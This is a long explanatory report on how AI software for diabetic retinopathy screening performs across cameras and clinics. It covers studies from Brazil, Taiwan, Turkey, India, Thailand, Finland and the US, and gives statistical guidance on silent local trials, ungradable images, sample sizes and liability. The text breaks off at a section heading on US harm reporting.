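Suppose the software's scores for healthy people follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for people with disease follow the same curve, but with a mean of 2.56. The manufacturer sets the operating threshold halfway between the two means, at 1.28, which gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

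The clinic then installs a camera with lower contrast, and every score falls by 0.5 while the threshold stays at 1.28. The average diseased score is now 2.06, which is 0.78 above the threshold, and sensitivity drops to 78%. Specificity rises to 96% because healthy scores have moved further below the threshold. The AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the software ranks people, and lowering every score by the same amount keeps that ranking the same.

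The table applies this shift and two others to 1,000 people, of whom 100 have disease.

| Effect of the new camera | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| All scores 0.5 lower | 0.965 | 78% | 96% | 78 | 34 |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 0.965 | 96% | 78% | 96 | 196 |
| Only diseased scores 0.5 lower | 0.927 | 78% | 90% | 78 | 90 |

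The case in the second row is the easiest to mistake for an improvement in practice. The software misses more than twice as many people with disease (22 instead of 10), but specialists receive far fewer unnecessary referrals.

In the last row, only the diseased eyes' scores fall, which brings them closer to the healthy eyes' scores. Blur might cause this by hiding lesions in diseased eyes while leaving healthy eyes looking healthy. When all scores fall equally, lowering the threshold to 0.78 restores sensitivity and specificity to 90%. When only the diseased scores fall, the same change restores sensitivity but cuts specificity to 78%, because the photographs contain less information for telling the two groups apart. A clinic can't lower the threshold itself, because the manufacturer fixes it.

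### A research model on Canon and Nikon photographs

Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, tested how well a research model carries over between two tabletop cameras. The photographs came from 8,524 patients at three outpatient eye centres in São Paulo, about 16% of whom had diabetes. Tang used RETFound-Green, a network that other researchers had trained on retinal photographs, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, and left the network's weights unchanged. Tang then trained simple classifiers on the numbers from Canon CR-2 photographs and ran them, without further training, on the numbers from Nikon NF5050 photographs.

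Tang reports the AUC for tasks with a yes-or-no answer and weighted kappa for the five-grade severity scale. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement with the human grade and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Task | Measure | Canon | Nikon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy, yes or no | AUC | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| Macular edema, yes or no | AUC | 0.952 | 0.952 |
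| Haemorrhage, yes or no | AUC | 0.804 | 0.569 |
| Severity grade, gradient-boosted trees | Weighted kappa | 0.692 | 0.527 |
| Severity grade, support vector machine | Weighted kappa | 0.635 | 0.705 |

The AUC of 0.946 in the first row shows that the classifier still usually gave diseased eyes higher scores than healthy ones. But a clinic needs to know whether a threshold chosen on Canon photographs would have kept its sensitivity on Nikon ones, and the AUC doesn't show that.

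The paper's main results table includes only the first of the two severity rows, for gradient-boosted trees, because they did best in validation on Canon photographs. The second row, for the support vector machine, comes from the appendix, where its agreement on Nikon photographs was higher than the trees' at all four image resolutions. The two classifiers' 95% intervals overlapped widely on Canon photographs but were far apart on Nikon photographs, at 0.478 to 0.577 for the trees and 0.657 to 0.752 for the support vector machine. Testing on the old camera therefore did not show which classifier would fail on the new one.

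The severity results also contradict Tang's conclusion that the choice of classifier matters less than the camera. At the resolution used in the table, agreement on Nikon photographs ranged from 0.074 to 0.705 depending on the classifier.

The study also does not show that the camera alone caused the differences. The two cameras were used on different patients, and specialists judged 18.6% of Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8% of Canon images. Nearly all of that gap came from photographs that showed the wrong area of the retina (15.8% against 4.8%). Focus was slightly better on the Nikon. Framing depends on the operator as well as the equipment, so some of the apparent camera effect may come from differences in how staff at the centres worked.

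### Commercial software on more than one camera

Two studies tested finished products on several cameras. VeriSee DR, which Acer sells in Taiwan, was trained on a large public collection of photographs taken with various cameras and on Taiwanese photographs taken with a Canon CR-2. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 1,407 photographs from three other camera series. EyeCheckup, one of the eight systems in the London comparison, comes from a company based at Akdeniz University in Antalya, Turkey. *Head to head comparison of diagnostic performance of three non-mydriatic cameras* (Doğan, Bilgin and colleagues, 2024) tested a locked version there on people with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

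| Software | Camera | Camera used for local training images? | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSee DR | Canon CR-2 (earlier trial) | Yes | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| VeriSee DR | Topcon NW400 | No | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| VeriSee DR | Topcon NW8 series | No | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| VeriSee DR | Kowa nonmyd 8 series | No | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| EyeCheckup | Canon CR-2 AF | Yes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| EyeCheckup | Topcon NW400 | Yes | 95.2% | 96.5% |
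| EyeCheckup | Optomed Aurora, handheld | Yes | 90.5% | 97.2% |

Tsai and colleagues found no significant difference between VeriSee's results on the four cameras, but sensitivity was lower and specificity higher on the NW400 than on the Canon, as in the example where every score falls. If VeriSee's scores followed the bell curves in that example, a uniform drop of about a third of a standard deviation would produce almost exactly these results. Chance could also produce them, since the 95% interval for sensitivity on the NW400 runs from 80.6% to 98.2%, which is compatible with no change or with a serious loss.

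The new cameras seemed to have a clearer effect when VeriSee was tested on detecting *any* retinopathy. Its specificity was only 57% to 74%, mostly because it reported mild disease in healthy eyes. The researchers suggest that it may have mistaken small camera artefacts for microaneurysms. These errors rarely affected the referable result, which depends on more extensive lesions. But a clinic that used the software to tell patients whether they have any retinopathy would give many healthy patients a false positive.

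The VeriSee study does not show how often the software would reject photographs in ordinary use, because an ophthalmologist removed the unreadable ones beforehand. The software accepted all the rest, as expected.

EyeCheckup's developers had added photographs from all three camera models, taken at the same hospital, to the training data, so the study is closer to a best case than a test of unfamiliar cameras. Even so, sensitivity was about five percentage points lower with the handheld camera, though the confidence intervals overlap. The study also excluded people with cloudy lenses or other obstructions, who are the hardest to photograph.

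The researchers planned to photograph everyone with all three cameras, but they reported results for 875 people with the Aurora, 704 with the Canon and 585 with the Topcon. The Aurora number is larger than the 865 people they counted as eligible. The Topcon results leave out about a third of the participants, and if those people were harder to photograph, the Topcon's reported 100% success rate in obtaining a result would be too high.

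Nurses at the hospital had to dilate the pupils of 31% of people for the Canon, 62% for the Aurora and 78% for the Topcon. In the IDx-DR trial, which used the same model of Topcon, 23.6% of people needed dilation. The rate depends on the patients, the room, the operator and how strict the software's quality check is, as well as the camera.

EyeCheckup had high specificity at its developers' own hospital in Antalya, but in London it flagged half of the visits by people with no retinopathy. The London study counted any sign of retinopathy as a positive result, while the Antalya study counted only more-than-mild disease, so the two figures come from different operating points. The difference is still large enough that a buyer should ask which operating point the manufacturer will install.

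### What handheld cameras can and cannot show

Some handheld cameras lose information before any software is involved. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* compared gradings of photographs from three commercial devices with an ophthalmologist's examination. Sensitivity for retinopathy was 77% with the Pictor Plus, 72% with the iNview and 18% with the Peek Retina, although that last figure is based on only 28 images. *Diagnostic accuracy of a smartphone-based device (VistaView) for detection of diabetic retinopathy* found that the device's photographs showed 69.7% of the referable disease that a Topcon camera showed.

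Other handheld cameras come close to tabletop quality. *Handheld Fundus Camera for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* compared the Optomed Aurora with a tabletop Nidek on 423 eyes. Two eyes were ungradable with the Aurora and four with the Nidek. Graders found moderate or worse retinopathy in 65 eyes with the Aurora and 64 with the Nidek. AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93% on a tabletop Topcon and 92% on the Aurora. Buyers therefore can't infer much about accuracy just from whether a camera is handheld.

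Even with a good camera, accuracy can vary widely between products. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) tested software from 21 companies on the same Aurora camera photographs of 156 people in northern Finland. Each company used its own threshold. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 13.3% to 96.7%, and specificity from 20% to 100%. Sixteen of the algorithms returned a result for everyone, while one returned no result for 28.2% of people.

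All 21 algorithms read the same photographs, so the spread must come from the software. Without a second camera, the study cannot show how much of the spread reflects poor adjustment to this one. Only eight of the algorithms had a CE mark, and the results identify each algorithm by letter, so the worst results may belong to products that were not on sale. AEYE Health and iHealthScreen, which were absent from the London and veterans' comparisons, took part, but readers can't tell which results are theirs. The sample was also unusual, because 50 of the 156 people came from a hospital eye clinic. Other retinal diseases were the most common cause of false alarms.

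### Adapting a system to a cheaper camera

Digital Diagnostics modified the IDx-DR algorithms for the RetinaVue 700, a handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye, with lower contrast and a smaller field than the two Topcon photographs provide. The company calls the adapted system LumineticsGo. No clearance granted up to July 2026 covers LumineticsGo.

In their 2024 trial, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 626 people at eight primary care sites and had a reading centre grade widefield photographs and OCT scans. Counted per person, sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity was 82.2%. Both passed a formal test with the same limits as in the IDx-DR trial. But although the company had worked to compensate for the camera, both were lower than the 87.4% and 89.5% recorded with the Topcon in the IDx-DR trial.

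The trial's reading centre experts also graded the handheld photographs on their own. Measured against the full examination, the experts detected 67.2% of diseased eyes and the software detected 79.6%, so much of the loss came from the photographs. The software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with vision-threatening disease. The experts missed the same 14, mainly because the lesions lay outside the picture. Twelve of these eyes had macular edema and two had proliferative disease.

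Abràmoff and colleagues' conclusion that the software outperforms the best human readers on these images is too strong, because the software and the experts balanced misses against false alarms differently. The software raised many false alarms (88.4% specificity) and the experts almost none (99.8%). A reader who flagged more doubtful eyes would also find more disease, so the figures don't show whether the software or the experts are better at distinguishing diseased from healthy eyes.

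The software's reported sensitivity of 79.6% may be an overestimate. In the researchers' worst-case analysis, which counts unreadable eyes as errors, sensitivity was 64.5%, or 220 of 341 eyes with disease. Of those 341 eyes, 311 were readable, which implies that the software flagged 220 of 311, or 71%. The 79.6% is probably higher because the planned statistical method gave extra weight to severe disease to match the mix expected in the wider population. Sensitivity is likely to be closer to 71% at a clinic whose patients have mostly mild disease.

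The argument for accepting the loss is that a cheaper camera lets a programme screen more people. The number of cases a programme finds is proportional to the share of people it screens, multiplied by the share of those who get a result and by the sensitivity. On the trial's figures, the handheld system would have to screen 7% more people than the Topcon system to find as many cases. It could easily do so if many clinics would otherwise have no camera.

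But this calculation leaves out false alarms. Among 1,000 people with a result, 200 of whom have disease, the handheld system would find about 163 cases and the Topcon system about 175. The handheld system would also refer about 142 healthy people to a specialist, compared with 84 for the Topcon. A clinic that already has a Topcon would therefore miss more cases and make more unnecessary referrals if it switched. The handheld system is still much better than no screening for a clinic that has no camera but has a specialist within reach.

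### The right camera in difficult conditions

Screening software can be less accurate than its manufacturer reports, even with the camera named on its label. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested VISUHEALTH-AI, Zeiss's CE-marked software, with its intended handheld camera, the Zeiss Visuscout 100. Field workers with little training went from house to house at 20 sites across India and photographed 11,199 people without dilating their pupils. Researchers in Singapore had developed the algorithm on photographs taken through dilated pupils.

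Human graders found referable retinopathy in 772 of 20,489 eyes (3.8%) and judged another 3,283 (16%) ungradable. Both groups need a hospital examination. The software referred 72.1% of the eyes in these two groups and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others.

Ungradable eyes make up four-fifths of the group that needed referral, so the 72.1% mostly measures how often the software matched graders in identifying ungradable photographs. It correctly labelled 62.7% of the eyes with referable retinopathy. Some patients with the other 288 eyes may still have been sent to a hospital because the software labelled those eyes ungradable, but the published figures don't show how many.

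These figures do give a minimum for the opposite error, in which the software reports no referable disease in an eye whose photographs the graders could not read. The software cleared about 1,130 eyes that needed referral. At most 288 of these had referable retinopathy, so at least 840 were ungradable, roughly a quarter of all ungradable eyes.

Results also varied between sites, even though all used the same software and camera model. Sensitivity for eyes needing referral ranged from 50% to 98%, and the share of ungradable eyes ranged from 1.5% to 38.8%. Poor photographs explain some of this variation. At the site with the most ungradable eyes, sensitivity was 55%.

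Ungradable images don't explain all the missed referrals. At another site, graders could read 92% of eyes and found referable retinopathy in 92 of them. The software cleared 70 eyes that needed referral, of which at most 18 were ungradable, so it must have cleared at least 52 of the 92 eyes with referable disease. Monitoring only the software's refusal rate would not have revealed this problem.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the software, which analysed only photographs centred on the macula, as its instructions require. Graders could also use photographs of the optic disc and may have found disease there, so Nunez do Rio and colleagues describe their results as a worst case. The graders also often disagreed with each other. For referable disease, kappa was 0.60 between the first and second grader and 0.47 between the software and the final grade. Missed cases can still harm patients,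 since disease visible only near the optic disc also needs treatment.

The researchers recommend that developers train software on photographs taken in the conditions where people will use it. They also prefer dilated pupils and fixed cameras where possible, but note that many countries restrict who may give dilating drops.

### How often software refused photographs in Thai clinics

Google tested its CE-marked system in Thailand, where about 200 retinal specialists serve roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere and waiting up to ten weeks for results. The software was expected to give a result in less than ten minutes.

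Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the software required better images than busy clinics could provide. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

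Patients whose images the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed no disease and the trip was unnecessary. They spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

In a later, larger study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) analysed 7,651 patients in the national programme, with regional retina specialists checking every image as a safeguard. Retinal Physician reports that the software rejected 8% to 39% of images in this study. That range cannot be the share of all patients left without a result, because the study referred only 31.5% of patients in total, including those referred for retinopathy,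 macular edema and poor eyesight as well as for ungradable images. The upper end of the range probably comes from particular clinics, or counts photographs that nurses then retook successfully.

A programme should therefore separately record the share of photographs that the software rejects, which determines how much time staff spend on retakes, and the share of people who leave without a result and so need an appointment elsewhere.

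The study also reports an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening disease. Accuracy here is the share of all results that are correct, and it can be high simply because the disease is uncommon. If 5% of people had vision-threatening disease, software that reported everyone as free of it would be 95% accurate.

### What happens to people without a result

Published sensitivity usually excludes people whose photographs the software cannot grade, so it can be high even when a programme misses many cases. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have disease. The software cannot grade the photographs of 200 of the 1,000, and its sensitivity is 95% among the other 800. If disease is equally common in both groups, 80 of the 100 cases have gradable photographs, and the software detects 76 of them. The other 20 cases are among the 200 people without a result, and the programme finds them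 only if those people have an eye examination.

| Ungradable people who are examined | Found by software | Found by examination | Total found, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 76 | 20 | 96 |
| Half | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| None | 76 | 0 | 76 |

The software's sensitivity is 95% in every row. The general formula is:

Share of cases found = (1 − *u*) × *s* + *u* × *f*

Here *u* is the share of people with disease whose photographs are ungradable, *s* is the sensitivity on readable photographs, and *f* is the share of ungradable people who are examined. The formula assumes that everyone with a positive result is examined and that the examination finds all disease, so real programmes will do somewhat worse.

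Disease may also be more common among people whose photographs the software cannot read. If it were twice as common, 33 of the 100 people with disease would have unreadable photographs, and the programme would find only 63 cases if none of those 33 were examined. Trials in US primary care suggest a smaller difference. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people with unreadable photographs had disease (30%), compared with 24% of those with a result. In the RetinaVue trial, the counts imply that 31% of unreadable eyes and 29% of readable eyes had disease. The difference could be larger at a clinic with many older patients, because cataract and long-standing diabetes both become more common with age.

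People referred for an eye examination often do not attend. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which 22% of those referred to an eye care provider in the usual way completed an examination. If 22% of the people with ungradable images in the example above attended, the programme would find about 80 of the 100 cases.

Examining all 200 patients with ungradable photographs would find the most disease, but it would also more than double the number of referrals. With a specificity of 90% on readable photographs, the software would flag 148 people, about half of whom have disease. Only one in ten of the 200 extra patients would have disease. A region with few specialists might be unable to see everyone referred.

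Dilating drops are usually the better first step, because staff can use them during the same visit. If 1,000 people were screened, retakes after dilation might cut the ungradable share from 20% to 5%. With sensitivity still at 95%, the programme would then find 90 cases if none of the 50 people still without a gradable image were examined, and 95 if all were. The number of cases found would depend much less on whether patients keep a second appointment.

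### How strict the quality check should be

The manufacturer sets the minimum image quality required for the software to analyze a photograph. A higher minimum makes the remaining results more accurate but leaves more people without a result.

This example compares two filters on the same 1,000 people. The strict one refuses 20%, as before. The lenient one refuses only the 5% with the worst photographs and accepts the other 15%, whose photographs are blurred or dark. Sensitivity on these borderline photographs is assumed to be 60%.

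| Ungradable people who are examined | Cases found, strict filter | Cases found, lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 90 |
| 60% | 88 | 88 |
| 22% | 80 | 86 |
| None | 76 | 85 |

The two filters find the same number of cases when 60% of people with ungradable photographs are examined, because the software's sensitivity on borderline photographs is also 60%. If a borderline photograph is refused, disease is found only if the patient goes on to be examined. Refusing these photographs therefore finds more cases than accepting them when the chance of an examination is higher than the software's sensitivity on photographs of that quality.

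The same filter can therefore work well at a clinic where an optometrist in the building can examine patients that day, and badly at one where the nearest specialist is hours away. A low published ungradable rate may reflect good photographs or a filter that lets bad ones through, so the rate alone cannot show whether a filter suits a clinic. In London, MONA cleared most of the visits that human graders judged ungradable, while EyeArt flagged nearly all of them.

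Counting missed cases also gives a rejected photograph the same weight as a false negative, although the false negative can do more harm. A patient whose photograph is rejected knows that the test failed and can try again, but a patient with disease who receives a negative result has no reason to return before the next scheduled screening and may ignore early symptoms. This is a reason to keep the image-quality filter somewhat stricter than the case count alone suggests.

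Human graders can often read photographs that the software rejects. A clinic that sends these photographs to a remote grader can therefore use a strict filter without sending every patient whose photograph was rejected to another appointment. Screening would no longer be fully autonomous for those patients, and they would have to wait for a result, but only those whose photographs the grader also couldn't read would need to travel.

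## Testing a cleared system at a new site before relying on it

Before anyone relies on a product's results, a clinic can test it on its own patients and camera by running the software in the background, treating patients as before, and comparing the software's results with independent grading. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation, meaning testing in the intended clinical setting without affecting patient care.

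### Checking the label and fixing the limits

The first and least expensive step is to compare the system's label with the clinic's camera model, the software version on offer, the number of photographs per eye, the clinic's rule on dilating drops and the patients it plans to screen. If any of these differ from the label, the published accuracy figures may not apply.

Before running the software, the clinic writes down the lowest sensitivity it will accept and the largest share of patients it can refer. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* recommends setting such standards in advance and registering them, as researchers do for clinical trials. A clinic that sets its limits after seeing the results can easily justify accepting a product it has already paid for. One starting point for the sensitivity limit is the English standard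 for human graders, which is above 85% for referable disease. Local capacity determines the referral limit. If specialists can see 150 people per 1,000 screened, software that flags 180 is unsuitable for autonomous use, however sensitive it is.

### Running the software silently

The clinic's usual staff then photograph every eligible patient. The software analyses the photographs, but nobody acts on its disease results. Operators should still see its messages about image quality so that they retake poor photographs, as they would in real use. A clinic with no existing screening service can send the photographs to a remote grader or refer everyone for an ordinary eye examination.

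In *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (2025), Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues set out the UK National Screening Committee's approach to evidence. They see silent trials as a way to confirm that accuracy shown elsewhere holds locally. These trials use current patients rather than archived data, and can reveal problems that appear only when the software is connected to the clinic's own systems. The trials cannot show whether patients will attend a referral or how staff will respond to the results.

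No agreed protocol exists for testing a cleared system at a new site. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe local evidence of performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how silent trials are run.

At least two graders should read the photographs without seeing the software's results or each other's grades, and a senior grader should settle disagreements. The photographs must include those of patients with negative software results, because a clinic that checks only flagged patients will find false alarms but not missed disease.

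### How many patients the test needs

The number of people with disease determines how precisely a test can measure sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* around an expected sensitivity *s*, the approximate number is:

People with disease = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *d*²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the clinic needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or about 138 people with disease. At 10% prevalence, it must enrol about 1,380 patients to find that many. If the software or the graders cannot read 10% of photographs, it must enrol about 1,530 to get the same number of usable results.

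Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, calculated intervals for 100, 300 and 600 cases when they planned the London comparison. The table also includes the 138-case example.

| People with disease | 95% interval if measured sensitivity is 90% | Patients at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 1,000 |
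| 138 | about 84% to 94% | 1,380 |
| 300 | 86.0% to 93.2% | 3,000 |
| 600 | 87.3% to 92.3% | 6,000 |

A study can enroll many patients but include very few cases. The Lodi study, *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, covered 1,051 people, of whom 25 had referable disease. The software flagged all 25, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity extended down to 86.3%. At that prevalence, a study would need about 5,800 patients to find 138 cases.

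### What enrichment saves, and how to weight the results

A clinic can greatly reduce the grading work by enriching the sample with people who have disease. Suppose existing care finds disease in 138 of 1,380 patients during a silent trial. Independent graders then read the photographs of all 138 and of a random one in six of the other 1,242, which comes to 345 patients, a quarter of the total.

Each of the 207 people in the random sample represents six patients, so the clinic multiplies their counts by six. These results are invented:

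| Group | People graded | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing care found disease | 138 | 126 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing care found none | 207 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 185 |
| Total without weighting | 345 | 127 | 13 | 20 | 185 |
| Total with weighting | represents 1,380 | 132 | 18 | 120 | 1,110 |

Sensitivity is 91% without weighting and 88% with it. The positive predictive value drops from 86% to 52% with weighting, so the clinic would badly underestimate its false referrals if it used the unweighted figures.

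The saving makes the sensitivity estimate less precise. One more missed case among the 207 would lower the weighted sensitivity from 88% to 85%. The simple formula above therefore no longer applies, and a clinic that can do more grading should grade more of the people who were cleared under existing care.

Adding patients from a hospital eye clinic to a test sample, as Kubin and colleagues did, distorts the mix of severity as well as the prevalence. If software detects 85% of mild cases and 99% of severe ones, its sensitivity is 92% in a sample with equal numbers of each. At a clinic where three-quarters of cases are mild, it is 88.5%. The clinic can correct for this by calculating sensitivity at each level of severity and weighting each result by its own share of cases at that level. Macdonald and colleagues accept enriched samples for studying rare or difficult cases, but not as a substitute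 for a large series of consecutive patients.

### Reporting the results and deciding

The clinic should report results by camera, site and age group, since a good average can hide poor results on one camera. Small groups limit what the clinic can conclude. If 138 cases are split equally between three cameras, the interval for each camera is about plus or minus 9 percentage points.

The main result should include ungradable cases. The London study counted them as positive, which suits triage. A clinic using autonomous screening should do the same only if it will actually examine those patients, and it should separately report how many leave without a result.

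The decision depends on the whole confidence interval as well as the central estimate:

- **Accept** the system if the interval for sensitivity lies entirely above the minimum and the clinic can handle the referrals.
- **Restrict** it if it passes only under some conditions. The clinic might use it with one camera, or keep human graders for older patients. If the interval includes the minimum, the clinic can extend the test.
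- **Reject** it if the interval lies entirely below the minimum, or if referrals would exceed capacity.

The minimum sensitivity a clinic chooses greatly affects how many people it needs to test. If true sensitivity is 90%, the clinic needs about 360 people with disease for an 80% chance of ruling out a sensitivity below 85%. It needs about 110 to rule out a sensitivity below 80%, and about 55 to rule out one below 75%, the minimum used in the IDx-DR trial.

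### Three systems in Indian public clinics

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested commercial software before using it in Punjab. They invited five companies. One declined, and a system with FDA clearance dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity. No US clearance granted up to July 2026 covers the camera they used, the low-cost 3Netra Classic, so checking the system's label would have given them reason to suspect that its US results might not hold with that camera.

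From March to June 2021, trained optometrists photographed 250 people at a primary health centre and a hospital diabetes clinic, without dilating drops. Patients first sat in a dark room for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen. The reference standard was a retina-trained ophthalmologist's grading. The three remaining systems reported disease in different ways, so the researchers compared them on whether they found *any* retinopathy in each eye.

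| System | Eyes flagged, of 500 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | 446 | 97.7% | 14.3% |
| AI 2 | 122 | 59.7% | about 87% (inferred) |
| AI 3 | 106 | 68.4% | 96.0% |

The paper gives full results only for AI 3, and the other rows are derived from the counts and ranges it reports. Its abstract gives the highest sensitivity as 80%, which is inconsistent with those counts.

The researchers chose AI 3, which was sensible given the three options, because AI 1 would have referred nearly everyone and AI 3 was better than AI 2 on both measures. But this doesn't show that AI 3 was good enough to use. It missed 42 of 133 eyes with retinopathy, and the researchers compared its sensitivity with the FDA's 85% benchmark without making that a condition of use. Many of the missed eyes may have had mild disease that needed no referral, so the test leaves open the most important question,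 which is how often AI 3 misses eyes that do need referral. The interval for sensitivity, 59.7% to 76.1%, is probably also too narrow, because it treats two eyes from one person as independent.

The project's advisers then asked the company to train the software to grade severity and macular edema and to follow referral guidelines. They also requested changes to the camera connection and the platform. The company finished within four months. A two-week pilot checked the equipment, internet connection and workflow.

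Because of these changes, the next clinic would not be using the software that had scored 68.4%. Retraining can improve one result and worsen another, so the new version needed its own accuracy test before anyone relied on it. The team could have started by running it on the stored photographs from the 250 people, which the company had not used for training. The team would still have needed new patients to test the new camera connection.

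### What happened when the clinic used the software

From February to June 2022, a community health centre in Moga district screened 343 people with the revised AI 3. Two new graders read every image independently, and a specialist settled their disagreements. For referable disease, sensitivity was 78.9%, which is consistent with the system flagging 86 of 109 diseased eyes, and specificity was 98.1%. For macular edema, sensitivity was only 26.5% (9 of 34 eyes).

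Duggal and colleagues report that sensitivity for any retinopathy rose from 68.4% to 99.6% after the changes, while specificity fell to 64.7%. But the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so sensitivity could not have been 99.6%. The printed results fit these counts if sensitivity and specificity were swapped, along with the two predictive values. In that case, sensitivity after the changes was about 65%, and the study gives no evidence that retraining improved it.

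Graders could not read the photographs of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software rejected only four of these eyes. The published figures imply that it gave about 43 of the others a no-referral result. If every eye with unreadable photographs needs an examination, the software identified about 93 of the 159 eyes that needed one, or 58%.

Some problems had nothing to do with the algorithm. Poor lighting and power problems at first made 26% of images ungradable, but measures such as a darkroom and sturdier equipment cut that to 4.4%. There were also problems with referrals that no accuracy test would have revealed. The clinic referred 64 people, but only nine are known to have followed the advice, and five of those went to facilities without eye care. Many of the others said they hadn't gone because of the harvest season.

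### What a site may adjust

A clinic can change the lighting, train its operators, use dilating drops more often if the label allows, and have people check some of the negative results. It can also choose between the manufacturer's approved settings, such as the second thresholds that six of the London systems offered. It should choose the setting before the final test and run that test with the exact setting it will use.

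Hospitals already do similar testing with other software. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how sites choose which of 124 possible findings should move an X-ray up the queue. The sites run the software silently, model how each choice would affect sensitivity and workload, and obtain local safety approval before going live.

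A threshold chosen to suit one set of patients will look better on those patients than on the next, so the clinic needs to check it on new ones. Adjusting the threshold may also not solve the problem. In the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review, one product had lower specificity than human graders at the manufacturer's threshold and at two adjusted ones.

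### Unapproved changes and responsibility for errors

Setting a threshold that the manufacturer has not had approved changes how the device decides who has disease, so the approved evidence no longer applies to it. Connecting an unlisted camera does not change the software's code, but the clearance does not cover that use. To add cameras in the United States, Eyenuk and AEYE Health each ran new studies and obtained a new clearance. A good local test does not extend a clearance, although it may help a clinic show that it took care.

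Who is legally responsible for a missed case depends on national law, the contract and what went wrong. In the European Union, Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation gives the manufacturer's obligations to anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. US law generally lets doctors use a device outside its label, but the clinic then has to do more to justify that choice. The manufacturer can also argue that its instructions ruled out the use that led to the error.

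Macdonald and colleagues list liability among the issues that need careful thought before deployment, but do not try to settle it. Before the first patient receives a result, a clinic should get the manufacturer's written confirmation of the supported camera, version and threshold, and agree in the contract who handles claims.

### Shared evaluation and the cost for small clinics

A clinic with 500 patients a year and 10% prevalence would need almost three years to find 138 cases, and the manufacturer might have replaced the software by then. This is a strong objection to asking every clinic for a full accuracy study, and a good reason for several clinics or a national programme to share one.

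For the London comparison, Fajtl and colleagues first gave companies 6,268 sample images to check that the software ran correctly on an independent server. The researchers and companies compared outputs and fixed any problems before running the software on about 1.2 million images. The team calculated that 100,000 visits would include too few Black patients with proliferative disease, so it set a target of 200,000 visits to measure detection with similar precision in each main ethnic group.

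Preparing the software took longer than running it. Verified installation took 96 to 460 days from invitation, partly because products had no common way to exchange data and some companies struggled to make cloud software run offline. Macdonald and colleagues propose a standard interface that companies would build once and use for both testing and routine care. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* calls for repeat studies as new products and versions appear. Companies that take part risk having a poor result published, but a good result is more credible than one from their own studies.

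Shared evaluation still doesn't settle how a system will perform at a particular site. An external review for the UK National Screening Committee found enough evidence to try some systems within the NHS, but much of it came from one London centre. The review recommends reporting results by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity, and suggests that human graders temporarily check more of the negative results. The committee did not yet recommend automated grading when it opened a consultation on the review in May 2026 (UK National Screening Committee, *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

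A small clinic can rely on a shared study for a precise estimate of sensitivity and use a cheaper local test to look for serious failures. A few hundred consecutive patients will show whether the software rejects or flags far more people than expected. The clinic can also test the software on 30 people with confirmed disease, including many mild cases. If true sensitivity is 90%, the chance of missing seven or more of them is less than 3%. That chance rises to about 98% if sensitivity has fallen to 60%, but only to about two in three if it has fallen to 75%. Clinics with the same camera, software and protocol should therefore pool their results to detect smaller losses.

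## What regulators require after clearance

No law in the United States, the European Union or Great Britain specifically requires anyone to measure and publish a screening system's sensitivity once clinics are using it. Manufacturers must record complaints, report serious harm and correct dangerous faults, and in Europe they must also plan how to collect evidence after sale. These duties work best for faults that somebody notices, but most cases of retinopathy that a system misses go unnoticed.

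### Who must report harm in the United States

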